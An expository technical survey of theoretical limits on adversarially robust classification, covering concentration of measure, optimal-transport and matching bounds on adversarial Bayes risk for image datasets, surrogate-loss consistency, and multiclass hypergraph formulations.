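In some high-dimensional spaces, expanding any set of non-negligible probability by a fairly small distance covers almost everything. This is concentration of measure. For the standard normal distribution in any number of dimensions, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that half-spaces grow least among all sets of the same probability. A half-space gains probability as slowly as a tail on the line, which gives a lower limit for every other set:

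| Probability of the set | After expansion by 1 | By 2 | By 3 | By 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.996 |
| 0.0001 | 0.003 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

These limits are the same in every dimension d, but a typical input has length √d. In 10,000 dimensions this length is 100, so an expansion by 5 is only 5% of the input's length.

Bit strings behave similarly. If all strings of 10,000 bits are equally likely, then for any set with probability 0.01, 99% of all strings differ from some string in the set in at most about 300 bits, or 3% of them.

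If label-0 inputs have a standard normal distribution and a classifier mislabels 1% of them, an adversary with a Euclidean budget of 3 can raise the error on this class to at least 75%. To keep the error under attack at 1%, the classifier can mislabel at most about one in 20 million unperturbed label-0 inputs.

The adversarial Bayes risk can still be small. If two such classes have centres 20 apart, the ordinary Bayes risk is Q(10), and a budget of 3 raises it to Q(7), about one error in a trillion. Concentration amplifies a classifier's existing errors, and when the classes are well separated, a classifier can make almost none. García Trillos and Murray similarly distinguish work on how hard it is to avoid adversarial examples completely from the question of how far a classifier can reduce their average effect.

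The effect also depends on the norm. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, an attacker can move a standard normal input in 10,000 dimensions a Euclidean distance of 5. But the set of inputs whose first coordinate exceeds 2.33 has probability 0.01, and expanding it by 0.05 in ℓ∞ only lowers the threshold to 2.28, which raises the probability to about 0.011. The risk therefore rises only slightly for a classifier whose errors depend on one coordinate with a large spread.

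Structured data need not concentrate. If half of the inputs lie in one cluster and half in another, and the clusters are more than ε apart, expanding the first cluster by ε leaves its probability at ½, however many dimensions the space has. The pixels of an image do not vary independently, so the limits for normal inputs or random bit strings do not apply to images, even though an image can have many thousands of pixel values.

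## How is the risk computed from data, and what does it say about image classifiers?

For a sample with n points in each class, the adversarial Bayes risk is a count divided by 2n. Link each label-0 point to every label-1 point at most 2ε away. A matching is a set of links with no point in common. If the largest matching has M links, the risk on the sample is

R̂*(ε) = M / (2n).

The hat means that p0 and p1 now put probability 1/n on each of their n sampled points. For common image datasets, the computed risk is zero at the perturbation budgets researchers usually study, yet trained networks make many errors at those budgets. Either the networks are far from optimal, or the samples are too sparse to show how much the classes overlap.

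### From couplings to matchings

A coupling of two such samples is an n × n table of probabilities in which every row and column adds up to 1/n. By Birkhoff's theorem, every such table is a weighted average of tables that pair each label-0 point with exactly one label-1 point. Its transport cost is the same weighted average of their transport costs, so some one-to-one pairing is optimal. Each pair more than 2ε apart adds 1/n to the transport cost, so an optimal pairing contains M close pairs and matches the leftover points arbitrarily. Hence D_ε = 1 − M/n, which gives the formula for the risk.

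Suppose label-0 points lie at 0, 1 and 2, and label-1 points at 1.5, 4 and 5. With ε = 0.3, links join points at most 0.6 apart. The only links are from 1 and 2 to 1.5, and a matching can use 1.5 only once, so M = 1 and the risk is 1/6. With ε = 1, links join points at most 2 apart, so 1.5 is linked to all three label-0 points and 4 is linked to 2. The largest matching has two links, such as 1 with 1.5 and 2 with 4, so M = 2 and the risk is 1/3.

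The risk can change only when a new link appears, which happens when ε equals half the distance between two points of opposite classes:

| Budget ε | New links | Largest matching | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | None | 0 | 0 |
| From 0.25 | 1–1.5 and 2–1.5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| From 0.75 | 0–1.5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| From 1 | 2–4 | 2 | 1/3 |
| From 1.5 | 1–4 and 2–5 | 3 | 1/2 |

The risk becomes positive when the adversary's budget reaches half the smallest distance between the classes, so a single pair of unusually similar points determines that budget. If only one pair is that close, the risk at that budget is 1/(2n), where n is the number of points per class. With n = 2,000, this is 0.00025.

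If the classes have different sizes n0 and n1 and every point counts equally, the risk is M/(n0 + n1).

### Which points the best classifier gives up

A cover is a set of points that includes at least one end of every link. It needs a separate point for each of the M links in a largest matching, so it has at least M points. By König's theorem, some cover has exactly M points when every link joins a point in one group to a point in the other.

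The best classifier leaves the points in such a cover unprotected and protects all the others. Protected points with different labels are not linked, so the adversary cannot move them to the same place. A rule that copies the label of the nearest protected point is therefore correct on every protected point under any allowed attack, and its risk on the sample is M/(2n).

In the example with ε = 0.3, the smallest cover is the point 1.5, and a cut-off at 3 protects the other five points. With ε = 1, there are two smallest covers. A cut-off at 2.5 leaves 1.5 and 2 unprotected, while a cut-off at 3.5 leaves 1.5 and 4 unprotected.

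A largest matching leads directly to a cover. For example, the matching 1–1.5 and 2–4 leaves out the label-0 point 0. A search from this point alternates between following any link to the other class and following a matching link back, until it finds no new points. Here it reaches 1.5 and then 1. The cover consists of the label-1 points that the search reached and the label-0 points that it missed, which are 1.5 and 2. Swapping the classes and starting from the unmatched label-1 point 5 gives the other cover. These searches follow the same chains as Bhagoji and colleagues' proof of the central theorem.

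Computing all the distances takes about n²d operations for n inputs per class with d coordinates each. The Hopcroft–Karp algorithm then finds a largest matching in at most about n^{2.5} steps, while a general assignment solver may need about n³. For 2,000 colour photographs per class with 3,072 values each, that is about 12 billion operations for the distances, then about 180 million steps with Hopcroft–Karp or 8 billion with a general solver. The distances don't depend on ε, so they can be computed once and reused for every ε.

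### Lower bounds for image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this method to classes 3 and 7 of three datasets, with 2,000 training images per class. In the usual numbering from 0, these classes are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST, and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They used SciPy's assignment solver and reported similar results for other pairs of classes.

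For comparison, networks were trained on images perturbed by projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly takes small steps that increase the network's loss and returns to the allowed ball whenever a step leaves it. The networks for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST had three convolutional layers and classified 99.9% of unperturbed images correctly. A larger network, a ResNet-18, reached 97% on CIFAR-10.

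| Dataset | ℓ∞ budget at which the bound leaves zero | Largest ℓ∞ budget at which training worked | ℓ2 budget beyond which training failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | About 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | About 0.5 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Just above 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.5 |

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 lets the adversary turn every image into the same uniform grey, and the risk is ½ for any dataset. At smaller budgets, the adversary can rarely make two digits indistinguishable, because some pixel is usually almost black in one image and almost white in the other, and one such pixel is enough to distinguish them.

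The ℓ2 results are more informative. Even where training worked, the networks' error rates were above the optimum. The gap grew with the budget and was largest on CIFAR-10. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that training eventually fails because the attack brings a large fraction of the data close to the decision boundary.

An ℓ2 budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a change of 0.027, or about 7/255, in every colour value. On MNIST, a budget of 3.8 corresponds to a change of 0.14 per pixel. The ℓ2 budget at which no classifier can beat guessing is much larger for the CIFAR-10 classes than for the other two pairs, partly because CIFAR-10 images contain more values, so the same change per value has about twice the Euclidean length as in MNIST. Yet training failed at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10 than on the other two pairs.

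The networks and the bound used the same images, so sampling doesn't explain this gap. A stronger attack might have found more errors, which would make the true gap on these images larger than the measured one.

Pydi and Jog used classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. They drew 5,000 images per class at random from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN (photographed house numbers). On CIFAR-10, the risk stays at zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255 (about 0.157). Every cat photograph in the data therefore differs from every dog photograph by more than 80/255 in at least one colour value.

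### How much noise produces a bound of 0.25

To obtain bounds above zero, Pydi and Jog replaced each image with a normal distribution centred on it. They matched the images of the two classes, then coupled the two normal distributions within each pair to get a lower bound on the risk. With noise of standard deviation σ* in every coordinate, the bound for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3 is 0.25, while the risk for the images without noise is 0.

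The standard deviation of the noise, σ*, is defined as half the mean distance between images of the two classes. Two images at the mean distance are then two standard deviations apart, like N(0,1) and N(2,1), so noise alone causes an error rate of Q(1), or about 0.159. An adversarial budget of 3 raises this to Q(1 − 3/σ*). If every matched pair lay at the mean distance, an error rate of 0.25 would imply that σ* is about 9, which is nine times the full range of a colour value. Noise this large, added to all 3,072 coordinates, typically moves an image about 28 times the mean distance between a cat image and a dog image.

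Pydi and Jog conclude that no algorithm can have an adversarial error below 0.25 at this budget, even when it trains on data with this noise. But the bound applies to classifying noisy images. Adding noise during training doesn't add it to the images the classifier later labels, so the bound doesn't limit the classifier's error on ordinary photographs.

### Trained networks in 2026

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under attack. The usual benchmark for CIFAR-10 uses all ten classes and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. That is a fifth of the budget at which the cat–dog risk was still zero.

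*VanillaBench* (2026) reports robust accuracies of 27% to 64% for the networks it covers, and accuracies of 82% to 94% on unperturbed images. Where it compares a robust network with an ordinary one of the same design, the robust network is 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed images. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, and reports a robust accuracy of 70.69% for the strongest.

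As of June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place on RobustBench. In 2024, they reported a robust accuracy of about 74% for it. Using scaling laws to extrapolate from networks of different sizes and amounts of training data, they predicted that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They also estimated that people reach only about 90%, because some perturbations within the budget change what the image shows. Neither figure is an upper bound for all classifiers, since the first is extrapolated from a particular way of training and the second is an estimate of human performance.

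A ten-class accuracy is not directly comparable with a two-class bound. Guessing is right 10% of the time with ten classes and 50% of the time with two, and a ten-class network has to distinguish each image from nine other classes. A risk of zero carries over to ten classes if it holds for all 45 pairs of classes. All images with different labels are then more than 2ε apart, so the nearest-neighbour rule makes no errors on the sample. A positive risk for one pair doesn't determine the ten-class risk.

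*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) compares the optimal error rate with a trained network's on the same three classes, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships and an ℓ2 adversary. At a budget where the optimal error rate is close to 0, a network trained with TRADES, a method that penalises changes in the prediction under attack, does not get much below 0.6, while guessing would give 0.667. In *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries*, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) likewise find that robust training falls short of the optimum at larger budgets when they measure cross-entropy, a common training loss.

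These gaps show that the networks are far from the best classifier for the sample. That classifier may just copy the label of the nearest stored image, and its success on the stored images is weak evidence that it would succeed on new ones.

### What a sample shows about the population

The sample optimum is on average no higher than the population optimum. To see why, take a region A that attains R*(ε) for the population. Its adversarial error rate on the sample is an ordinary average over independent inputs, with expected value R*(ε). The sample optimum is the minimum over all regions, including those fitted to this particular sample, so it can't exceed the error rate of A. Hence

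E[ R̂*(ε) ] ≤ R*(ε).

Suppose we draw one point per class, from N(0,1) and N(2,1), and set ε = 0.5. The sample optimum is ½ if the two points are at most 1 apart and 0 otherwise. Its average is 0.111, whereas the population risk is 0.309. At ε = 0, the sample optimum is zero for every sample size n, because two draws from continuous distributions never coincide, but the Bayes risk is 0.159.

Larger samples reduce this bias. A classifier's error rate on n + 1 points per class is the average of its error rates on the smaller samples that leave out one point from each class. The minimum of an average is at least the average of the minima, so the expected sample optimum never falls as n grows.

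In high dimensions, the bias can remain extreme at any realistic sample size. Suppose both classes have the same standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions. No classifier can do better than guessing, so the risk is ½ at every budget. The distance between two independent draws averages about 78, with a standard deviation of about 1. With 5,000 points per class, there are 25 million cross-class pairs, and the closest pair is about 73 apart. The sample optimum is therefore zero, rather than ½, for every Euclidean budget up to about 36.

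A computed risk of zero on a finite sample therefore does not show that robust classification is possible. Pydi and Jog give the same warning about their CIFAR-10 result, and think it unreasonable to expect a perfectly robust classifier under very strong perturbations.

A clearly positive sample value is more informative. The error rate of the best population region A on the sample averages 2n independent outcomes, so Hoeffding's inequality limits how far it can exceed R*(ε). Since the sample optimum is never above this error rate,

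P( R̂*(ε) ≥ R*(ε) + t ) ≤ exp(−4nt²).

For a budget chosen in advance, the population risk is therefore at least the sample value minus √(ln 20 / 4n), with 95% confidence. The subtracted term is 0.019 for 2,000 points per class and 0.012 for 5,000, regardless of dimension. The sample value gives no comparable upper bound on the population risk, as the example with identical classes shows.

If p0 and p1 have densities, the sample optimum converges to R*(ε) as n grows, because the population risk changes continuously with the budget. Without densities, the sample optimum may not converge to R*(ε). For example, let label-0 inputs be uniform on a vertical line segment in the plane, and label-1 inputs uniform on a parallel segment exactly 2ε to its right. The adversary can move every input to the line halfway between them, so the Euclidean risk is ½. But two sampled points with different labels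 are within 2ε of each other only if they have the same height, which happens with probability zero, so the sample optimum is 0 for every n. With any slightly larger budget, it converges to the correct value of ½.

### What a learner can achieve with n examples

The sample optimum tends to be below R*(ε), but a classifier learned from the sample usually has a risk above R*(ε) on new inputs and can't have one below it. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate this excess risk for a model in which the classes are normal with means μ and −μ and identity covariance. The learner isn't given μ, but it is given the distribution of μ, whose d coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/m.

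After n labelled examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is the sum of the inputs, after reversing the sign of those labelled −μ, divided by m + n. For large d, the squared length of this estimate is close to dn/(m(m + n)), compared with d/m for μ itself. Given what the learner knows, a new input comes from one of two normal distributions centred on the estimate and its negative, so the earlier formula for normal distributions gives the lowest possible error.

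For example, let d be 10,000 and m be 2,500, so that μ has a length of about 2:

| Labelled examples | Lowest error without an adversary | Lowest error with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 0.079 | 0.180 |
| 25,000 | 0.028 | 0.080 |
| μ known exactly | 0.023 | 0.067 |

With 2,500 examples, the estimate is only about 1.41 long, so a budget of 0.5 removes a larger fraction of its length than of μ's.

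The proof assumes that the covariance of a new input is the identity. The covariance should be 1 + 1/(m + n) times the identity, because the learner is still uncertain about μ. This correction makes no visible difference in the table.

Schmidt and colleagues studied an ℓ∞ version of this problem in 2018. Their upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed for robust learning differed by a factor of log d, and Bhagoji and colleagues' exact formula closes this gap.

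### Central limit theorems for a penalised adversary

A central limit theorem describes how much an estimate varies from sample to sample. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove two such theorems for adversarial risk. The theorems apply when the adversary can move an input any distance but incurs a penalty for the move, not when it has a hard budget of ε per input. The adversary maximizes the error rate minus the average penalty. The main example is the penalty (‖x′ − x‖/ε)^q with q above 1. More generally, the penalty must be a strictly convex function of the move, grow faster than linearly, and meet a technical condition on its shape. This excludes the two penalties that Pinot and colleagues used, a fixed penalty for each input moved and a penalty proportional to distance. Kim and Kwon allow classifiers to answer at random, so an equilibrium always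 exists in their game.

With two classes, the cheapest way to merge a pair of inputs is still to move both to the midpoint, at a total penalty of 2(‖x0 − x1‖/2ε)^q. Each link in the matching problem now has the weight

1 − 2 ( ‖x0 − x1‖ / 2ε )^q,

and the penalised risk on a sample is the largest total weight of a matching, divided by 2n. In the example with six points, ε = 1 and q = 2, the links from 1.5 to 1 and to 2 each have a weight of 0.875. All other weights are negative, so the adversary doesn't use those links. The penalised risk is 0.875/6, or about 0.146, compared with 1/3 under the hard budget.

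The weight is at most 1 and is negative for points more than 2ε apart, so the penalised risk never exceeds the hard-budget risk with the same ε. As q grows, the weight approaches 1 for every distance below 2ε, so the penalty behaves increasingly like a hard budget.

Kim and Kwon exclude the hard budget because its risk can jump when the data change slightly. In their example, three equally likely classes sit at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary has an ℓ1 budget of 1. The adversary can move all three points to the origin, which raises the risk to ⅔. If the third point shifts even slightly to the left, the risk drops to ⅓.

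Their first theorem concerns n labelled examples drawn from the whole population, so the number in each class is random. Let R̂ be the penalised risk on this sample. Then √n (R̂ − E[R̂]) converges to a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Var g(X, Y). For an input x with label y, g(x, y) is the value that the best classifier guarantees, which is the minimum, over all x′, of the probability that it answers y at x′ plus the penalty for moving from x to x′.

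Since g lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most ¼, and the standard error of the penalised risk for 10,000 examples is at most about 0.005. But the theorem centres R̂ on its own average, which may be below the population risk for the same reason as under a hard budget. An interval based on the theorem can therefore be narrow and still miss the population risk.

The second theorem removes this problem by smoothing both the sample and the population with noise that has a sufficiently smooth density, much as Pydi and Jog did with their images. The difference between the two smoothed risks, multiplied by √n, converges to a normal distribution with mean 0. Gaussian noise works if the data don't have too many extreme values and the supports of the class distributions have boundaries of volume zero. The result applies to the risk for noisy inputs, and it doesn't specify how large n must be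 before the normal approximation is accurate.

### Why the limits need a unique solution

Both theorems require the function g to be unique, because the limiting variance depends on it. Kim and Kwon prove that g is unique if the two classes' distributions have densities and connected supports and the best attack leaves some inputs unmatched.

If the attack matches every input, one can add a constant a to g for one label and subtract it for the other. When the classes are equally likely, this leaves the average unchanged but changes the variance, because the number of examples with each label is random. The theorems therefore don't cover this case.

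The proof uses optimal partial transport, which may leave some mass where it is. Kim and Kwon add to each class a copy of the mass that the other class leaves unmatched. This gives the two distributions equal mass and turns the problem into ordinary optimal transport, where g is known to be unique up to a constant. On unmatched inputs g must equal 1, which fixes the constant. With three or more classes, they prove the best attack is unique if the distributions have densities and connected supports, but their central limit theorems assume that g is unique.

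### How many examples are enough?

Kim and Kwon also bound how much worse the best classifier for the sample does on the population than the best classifier for the population. Its excess penalised risk is at most a constant times the W1 distance between the sample and the population, where W1 also counts differences in labels. The proof works because the penalty alone determines a limit on how fast g can change. Under a hard budget, g can jump from 0 to 1, so the proof fails.

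If the inputs have a finite third moment, the expected excess is at most of order n^{−1/2} in one dimension, n^{−1/2} √(log n) in two dimensions and n^{−1/d} in d ≥ 3 dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, halving this bound requires multiplying the number of examples by 2^3072, a 925-digit number.

The bound improves if the data are bounded and occupy a set of lower dimension. The exponent then depends on k, which can be any number greater than both 2 and the suitably defined dimension of that set. If k were 20, halving the bound would take about a million times as many examples. These rates are upper limits, so the actual excess may fall faster for a particular dataset.

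## Does the result hold for training losses and for more than two classes?

The formula R*(ε) = ½ [ 1 − D_ε ] applies to the error rate of two-class classifiers. Engineers train networks on smoother losses such as cross-entropy, often with ten or more classes. Minimising such a loss under attack achieves the adversarial Bayes risk for some distributions but not for others. With three or more classes, groups of inputs determine the risk, rather than couplings of two inputs.

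### Surrogate losses and consistency

A small change in a network's parameters usually leaves its number of errors unchanged, so the 0-1 loss gives gradient descent nothing to follow. Instead, the network outputs a score f(x) and predicts label 1 when the score is positive. Training minimises a surrogate risk,

R^φ(f) = ½ ( E[ φ(f(X1)) ] + E[ φ(−f(X0)) ] ),

where φ is a continuous loss that never increases with the score and tends to 0 for large scores. With two labels, cross-entropy amounts to the logistic loss φ(t) = ln(1 + e^{−t}). Another common choice is the hinge loss, max(1 − t, 0). Both are convex. Adversarial training replaces each input's loss by the largest loss within distance ε of it, which gives the adversarial surrogate risk.

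A loss is consistent for a distribution if driving the surrogate risk to its minimum always drives the error rate to its minimum. It is adversarially consistent if the same holds when both are measured under attack. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe proved in 2006 that, without an adversary, a convex loss is consistent for every distribution exactly when it is differentiable at zero with a negative slope there. The logistic and hinge losses meet this condition.

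### How a convex loss can fail under attack

Frank describes a counterexample from Meunier and colleagues. Both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε around the origin, so no classifier does better than guessing. The score is −1/n at the origin and 1/n everywhere else. The adversary can move any input either to the origin or to a point with a positive score, so it can make the classifier wrong on every input. The adversarial risk is therefore 1 for every n, while a constant classifier has a risk of ½.

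This barely affects the surrogate risk. Every input has a worst-case loss of φ(−1/n), which tends to φ(0) as n grows. No score can have a surrogate risk below φ(0) here, because ½ [ φ(t) + φ(−t) ] is at least φ(0) by convexity. With the logistic loss and n = 100, the surrogate risk is 0.698 and the minimum is 0.693.

At inputs where both labels are equally likely, the sign of the score affects the error only when there is an adversary. If the score changes sign within the adversary's reach of such an input, the adversary can move the input to get whichever sign is wrong.

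Meunier and colleagues concluded in 2022 that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions. Frank and Niles-Weed then showed that a loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions exactly when ½ [ φ(t) + φ(−t) ] is below φ(0) for some t. One such loss is the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative scores and falls linearly to 0 at a score of ρ. Even when both labels are equally likely, its average is lower for a score that favors one label than for a score of 0. In the counterexample, the oscillating score has a surrogate risk of 1, while a constant score of ρ has a risk of ½.

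### When convex losses work

For a particular distribution, a convex loss may still be adversarially consistent. Frank proves that, if the data have densities, this happens exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. This means that relabelling any of the points on which two best regions disagree never raises the risk. The theorem covers every loss for which the lowest value of ½ [ φ(t) + φ(−t) ] is φ(0), which includes all convex losses. The loss must also be consistent without an adversary. The published statement omits this condition, but it is needed because a convex loss with a kink at zero can fail even when the best classifier is unique.

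For N(0,1) and N(2,1), the logistic loss is therefore adversarially consistent for budgets below 1 but not for budgets of 1 or more. For two normal distributions with the same mean and different variances, the loss is adversarially consistent at every budget.

It fails at every positive budget in the earlier example with movable cut-offs, where inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and one label is three times as likely as the other on each side of 0. With ε = 0.2, the lowest adversarial logistic risk is 0.664, attained by a score of −0.59 below −0.2, 0 between −0.2 and 0.2, and 0.59 above 0.2. If the 0 is replaced with 1/n on [−0.1, 0.1] and −1/n on the rest of the middle interval, the adversarial logistic risk tends to this minimum as n grows. But for every n, the resulting classifier assigns label 1 to [−0.1, 0.1] and to everything above 0.2, so its adversarial risk stays at 0.51, while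 the optimum is 0.40.

If the adversarial Bayes risk is 0, densities are unnecessary: every loss that is consistent without an adversary is then also adversarially consistent.

### Bounds on the remaining error

Consistency describes behavior in the limit, but training stops before reaching it. In work on surrogate risk bounds, Frank bounds the excess adversarial risk, R_ε(f) − R*(ε), in terms of the excess surrogate risk.

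The simplest bound applies when R*(ε) is 0. If the adversary can cause an error on an input, the score is zero or has the wrong sign somewhere within the adversary's reach, so the worst-case loss for that input is at least φ(0). The adversarial risk is therefore at most the adversarial surrogate risk divided by φ(0). For the logistic loss, φ(0) is ln 2, so if the surrogate risk is 0.01, the error rate under attack is at most about 0.0144.

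A second bound applies if some attack that is worst for the surrogate leaves no input nearly ambiguous, so that the probability of label 1 stays at least c away from ½. Write C(η) for the lowest average loss at an input that has label 1 with probability η. Then

excess adversarial risk ≤ (3 + √5)/2 × excess surrogate risk / [ φ(0) − C(½ − c) ].

Suppose the inputs are uniform on two intervals that are at least 2ε apart, and label 1 has probability ¼ on one and ¾ on the other. Leaving every input in place is then an optimal attack, so c is ¼. The excess surrogate risk is multiplied by about 20 for the logistic loss and by 5.2 for the hinge loss. The condition must hold after the attack. In the example with movable cut-offs, the original data satisfy the condition with c = ¼, but the attack creates ties.

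For losses that are adversarially consistent for all distributions, the formula holds with c = 0. The ρ-margin loss has a better bound, with a factor of 1.

Overlapping normal distributions satisfy no such condition, because some inputs are arbitrarily close to a tie. Frank's third bound covers them, and it holds for convex losses such as the logistic and hinge losses whenever the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The bound depends on how much probability lies near ties after the attack, and it can be very weak. For N(0,1) and N(1,1) with ε = 0.25, an excess logistic risk of 10⁻¹⁰ guarantees only that the excess adversarial risk is at most about 0.26. Frank suspects that one of the constants is an artefact of the proof, and it is not known whether the bounds are optimal.

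### The lowest possible cross-entropy

Another way to handle training losses is to compute the lowest value of the loss itself that any classifier can reach under attack. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* does this for cross-entropy and other convex losses.

For each point in a finite sample, let ψ be the lowest probability that the classifier assigns to the point's true label anywhere within distance ε. If the adversary can move several points with different labels to the same place, their ψ values add up to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities there add up to 1. Under these constraints, the optimal cross-entropy is the lowest average of −ln ψ, and the optimal error rate is the lowest average of 1 − ψ.

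In the earlier sample with label-0 points at 0, 1 and 2, label-1 points at 1.5, 4 and 5, and ε = 0.3, accepting an error at 1.5 gives the lowest error rate, 1/6. The cross-entropy of this choice is infinite, because ψ would be 0 at 1.5. Since the adversary can merge 1.5 with 1 or with 2, the lowest average cross-entropy is 0.318, reached with ψ = ⅓ at 1.5 and ⅔ at 1 and 2. Because −ln ψ is never below 1 − ψ, 1/6 is also a lower bound for cross-entropy, but it is only about half the true minimum.

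The paper computes these bounds for three classes of 20 points in the plane, drawn from normal distributions, and for 50 MNIST images each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. It uses the 0-1 loss, cross-entropy and losses that lie between them. As expected, the bounds rise with the budget and are highest for cross-entropy. For the points in the plane, a large enough budget raises the bounds to the loss of a uniform guess among three classes, which is ⅔ for the 0-1 loss and ln 3, or about 1.10, for cross-entropy.

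The calculation for the digits included conflicts among at most two or three classes at a time. This can only lower the bound, and it made little difference at small budgets. With large budgets in the maximum norm, the solver did not converge for cross-entropy within the allowed number of steps, but an intermediate loss still gives a valid lower bound that is higher than the one from the 0-1 loss.

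### Three classes at three points

Suppose three equally likely classes each consist of a single point, and the three points form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2. The adversary can move a point by up to a fixed Euclidean distance.

| Budget ε | How the ε-balls meet | Best deterministic risk | Best randomised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Not at all | 0 | 0 |
| From 1 to 1.155 | In pairs only | 2/3 | 1/2 |
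| From 1.155 | All three together | 2/3 | 2/3 |

When the balls overlap only in pairs, a deterministic classifier can protect only one class, because any two balls share a point that can have only one label. A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible classes with equal probability wherever two balls overlap, so it is right with probability ½ whichever class the adversary attacks. No classifier can guarantee a higher probability for every class, because the probabilities it gives to two classes at a shared point add up to at most 1.

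Once all three balls share a point, the adversary can move every input there. The three probabilities of a correct answer then add up to at most 1, and the coin toss no longer helps.

In both of the last two rows, the three points are all within 2ε of one another, and each pair on its own has a two-class risk of ½. Knowing which pairs the adversary can merge is therefore not enough to find the three-class risk. The maximum norm is an exception because its balls are boxes with parallel sides, and any collection of such boxes in which every two intersect has a common point. Even under that norm, a randomised classifier can do better than a deterministic one. Suppose five equally likely points with three labels form a ring in which the adversary can merge only neighbours, and neighbours always have different labels. A deterministic classifier can protect at most two of the five points, for a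 risk of 0.6, while a randomised one can reach 0.5.

With unequal class probabilities, the third ball matters only if no class has a probability above ½. If one class does, always predicting that class is optimal in both cases. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* derives this, although its printed formulas for the loss give the accuracy instead.

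The risk can also jump when a point moves slightly, as in Kim and Kwon's earlier example with an ℓ1 budget, where it drops from ⅔ to ⅓. The three points in that example are each exactly 2ε from the other two, so moving one slightly outwards separates its ball from both of the others. Kim and Kwon note that the risk is upper semicontinuous, meaning that as data approach a limiting distribution, the risk can jump up at the limit but not down. A jump of this kind also occurs with two classes at points exactly 2ε apart.

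### Grouping more than two inputs

D_ε comes from pairing inputs. For K classes, *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) replaces the pairs with groups of up to K inputs. Multimarginal transport couples several distributions rather than the usual two.

An adversary that can move each input by at most ε divides all the probability into groups. Each group is either a single input or several inputs that have different labels and can all move to a common point. At that point, the classifier's probabilities of a correct answer add up to at most 1 across the group's labels, so a group in which each label has mass m adds at most m to the accuracy. The best achievable accuracy, 1 − R*(ε), is the smallest total of these masses that the adversary can get by choosing the groups.

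In the triangle where the balls meet only in pairs, three groups of two inputs, each with mass 1/6, cover all the inputs, so the accuracy is ½. If all three balls meet, one group of mass ⅓ is enough, and the accuracy is ⅓. With two classes, the groups are pairs and single inputs, and the formula reduces to the one with D_ε.

Forming the largest groups is not always best for the adversary, because a group of three may use up inputs that could each have merged with a different input. García Trillos and colleagues also show that the adversary's choice can be written as a barycentre problem. The adversary moves each class distribution, weighted by its prior, and then finds the measure with the smallest total mass that is at least as large as every moved distribution everywhere. That total mass is again the best achievable accuracy.

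### Conflict hypergraphs and their cost

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* describes the same problem from the classifier's side for finite samples. It builds a conflict hypergraph whose vertices are the data points and whose hyperedges are the sets of differently labeled points that the adversary can move to the same input. Let q be the probability that the classifier is right about a point under the worst attack. The optimal accuracy is the highest average of q for which the values on every hyperedge sum to at most 1.

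Every q that meets these constraints corresponds to some classifier. At any location, the classifier gives each class a probability equal to the largest q among that class's points within reach. Those points form a hyperedge, so the probabilities add up to at most 1, and the classifier can assign any remaining probability arbitrarily.

This is a linear program. With two classes, it always has a solution in which every q is 0 or 1, and the earlier matching method finds it. With more classes, the solution may need fractions such as the ½ in the triangle. Finding the best deterministic classifier then becomes a maximum-weight independent set problem, which is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

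The linear program can be enormous. The CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 images in each of ten classes, so there are about 5,001¹⁰, or 10³⁷, possible hyperedges. García Trillos and colleagues warn that standard multimarginal solvers may require too much computation beyond about four classes.

Leaving out large hyperedges makes the problem smaller and still gives a lower bound on the risk. Keeping only pairs of images has the same effect as telling the classifier two candidate labels, one of which is correct. In experiments with three classes of 1,000 images each, from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, this shortcut changed the result only when the optimal risk exceeded 0.4. For all ten classes of CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean budget of 3, including the roughly 3 million hyperedges with three images and 10 million with four did not change the bound.

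At small budgets, these lower bounds nearly match an upper bound based on a guarantee that a sufficiently good deterministic classifier exists. So neither large groups nor randomisation matters much on these datasets at the budgets researchers usually study. The upper bound becomes loose at a budget of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Combining the risks of all 45 two-class problems gives a lower bound that takes less computation but is much looser than the one from the hypergraph with pairs only.
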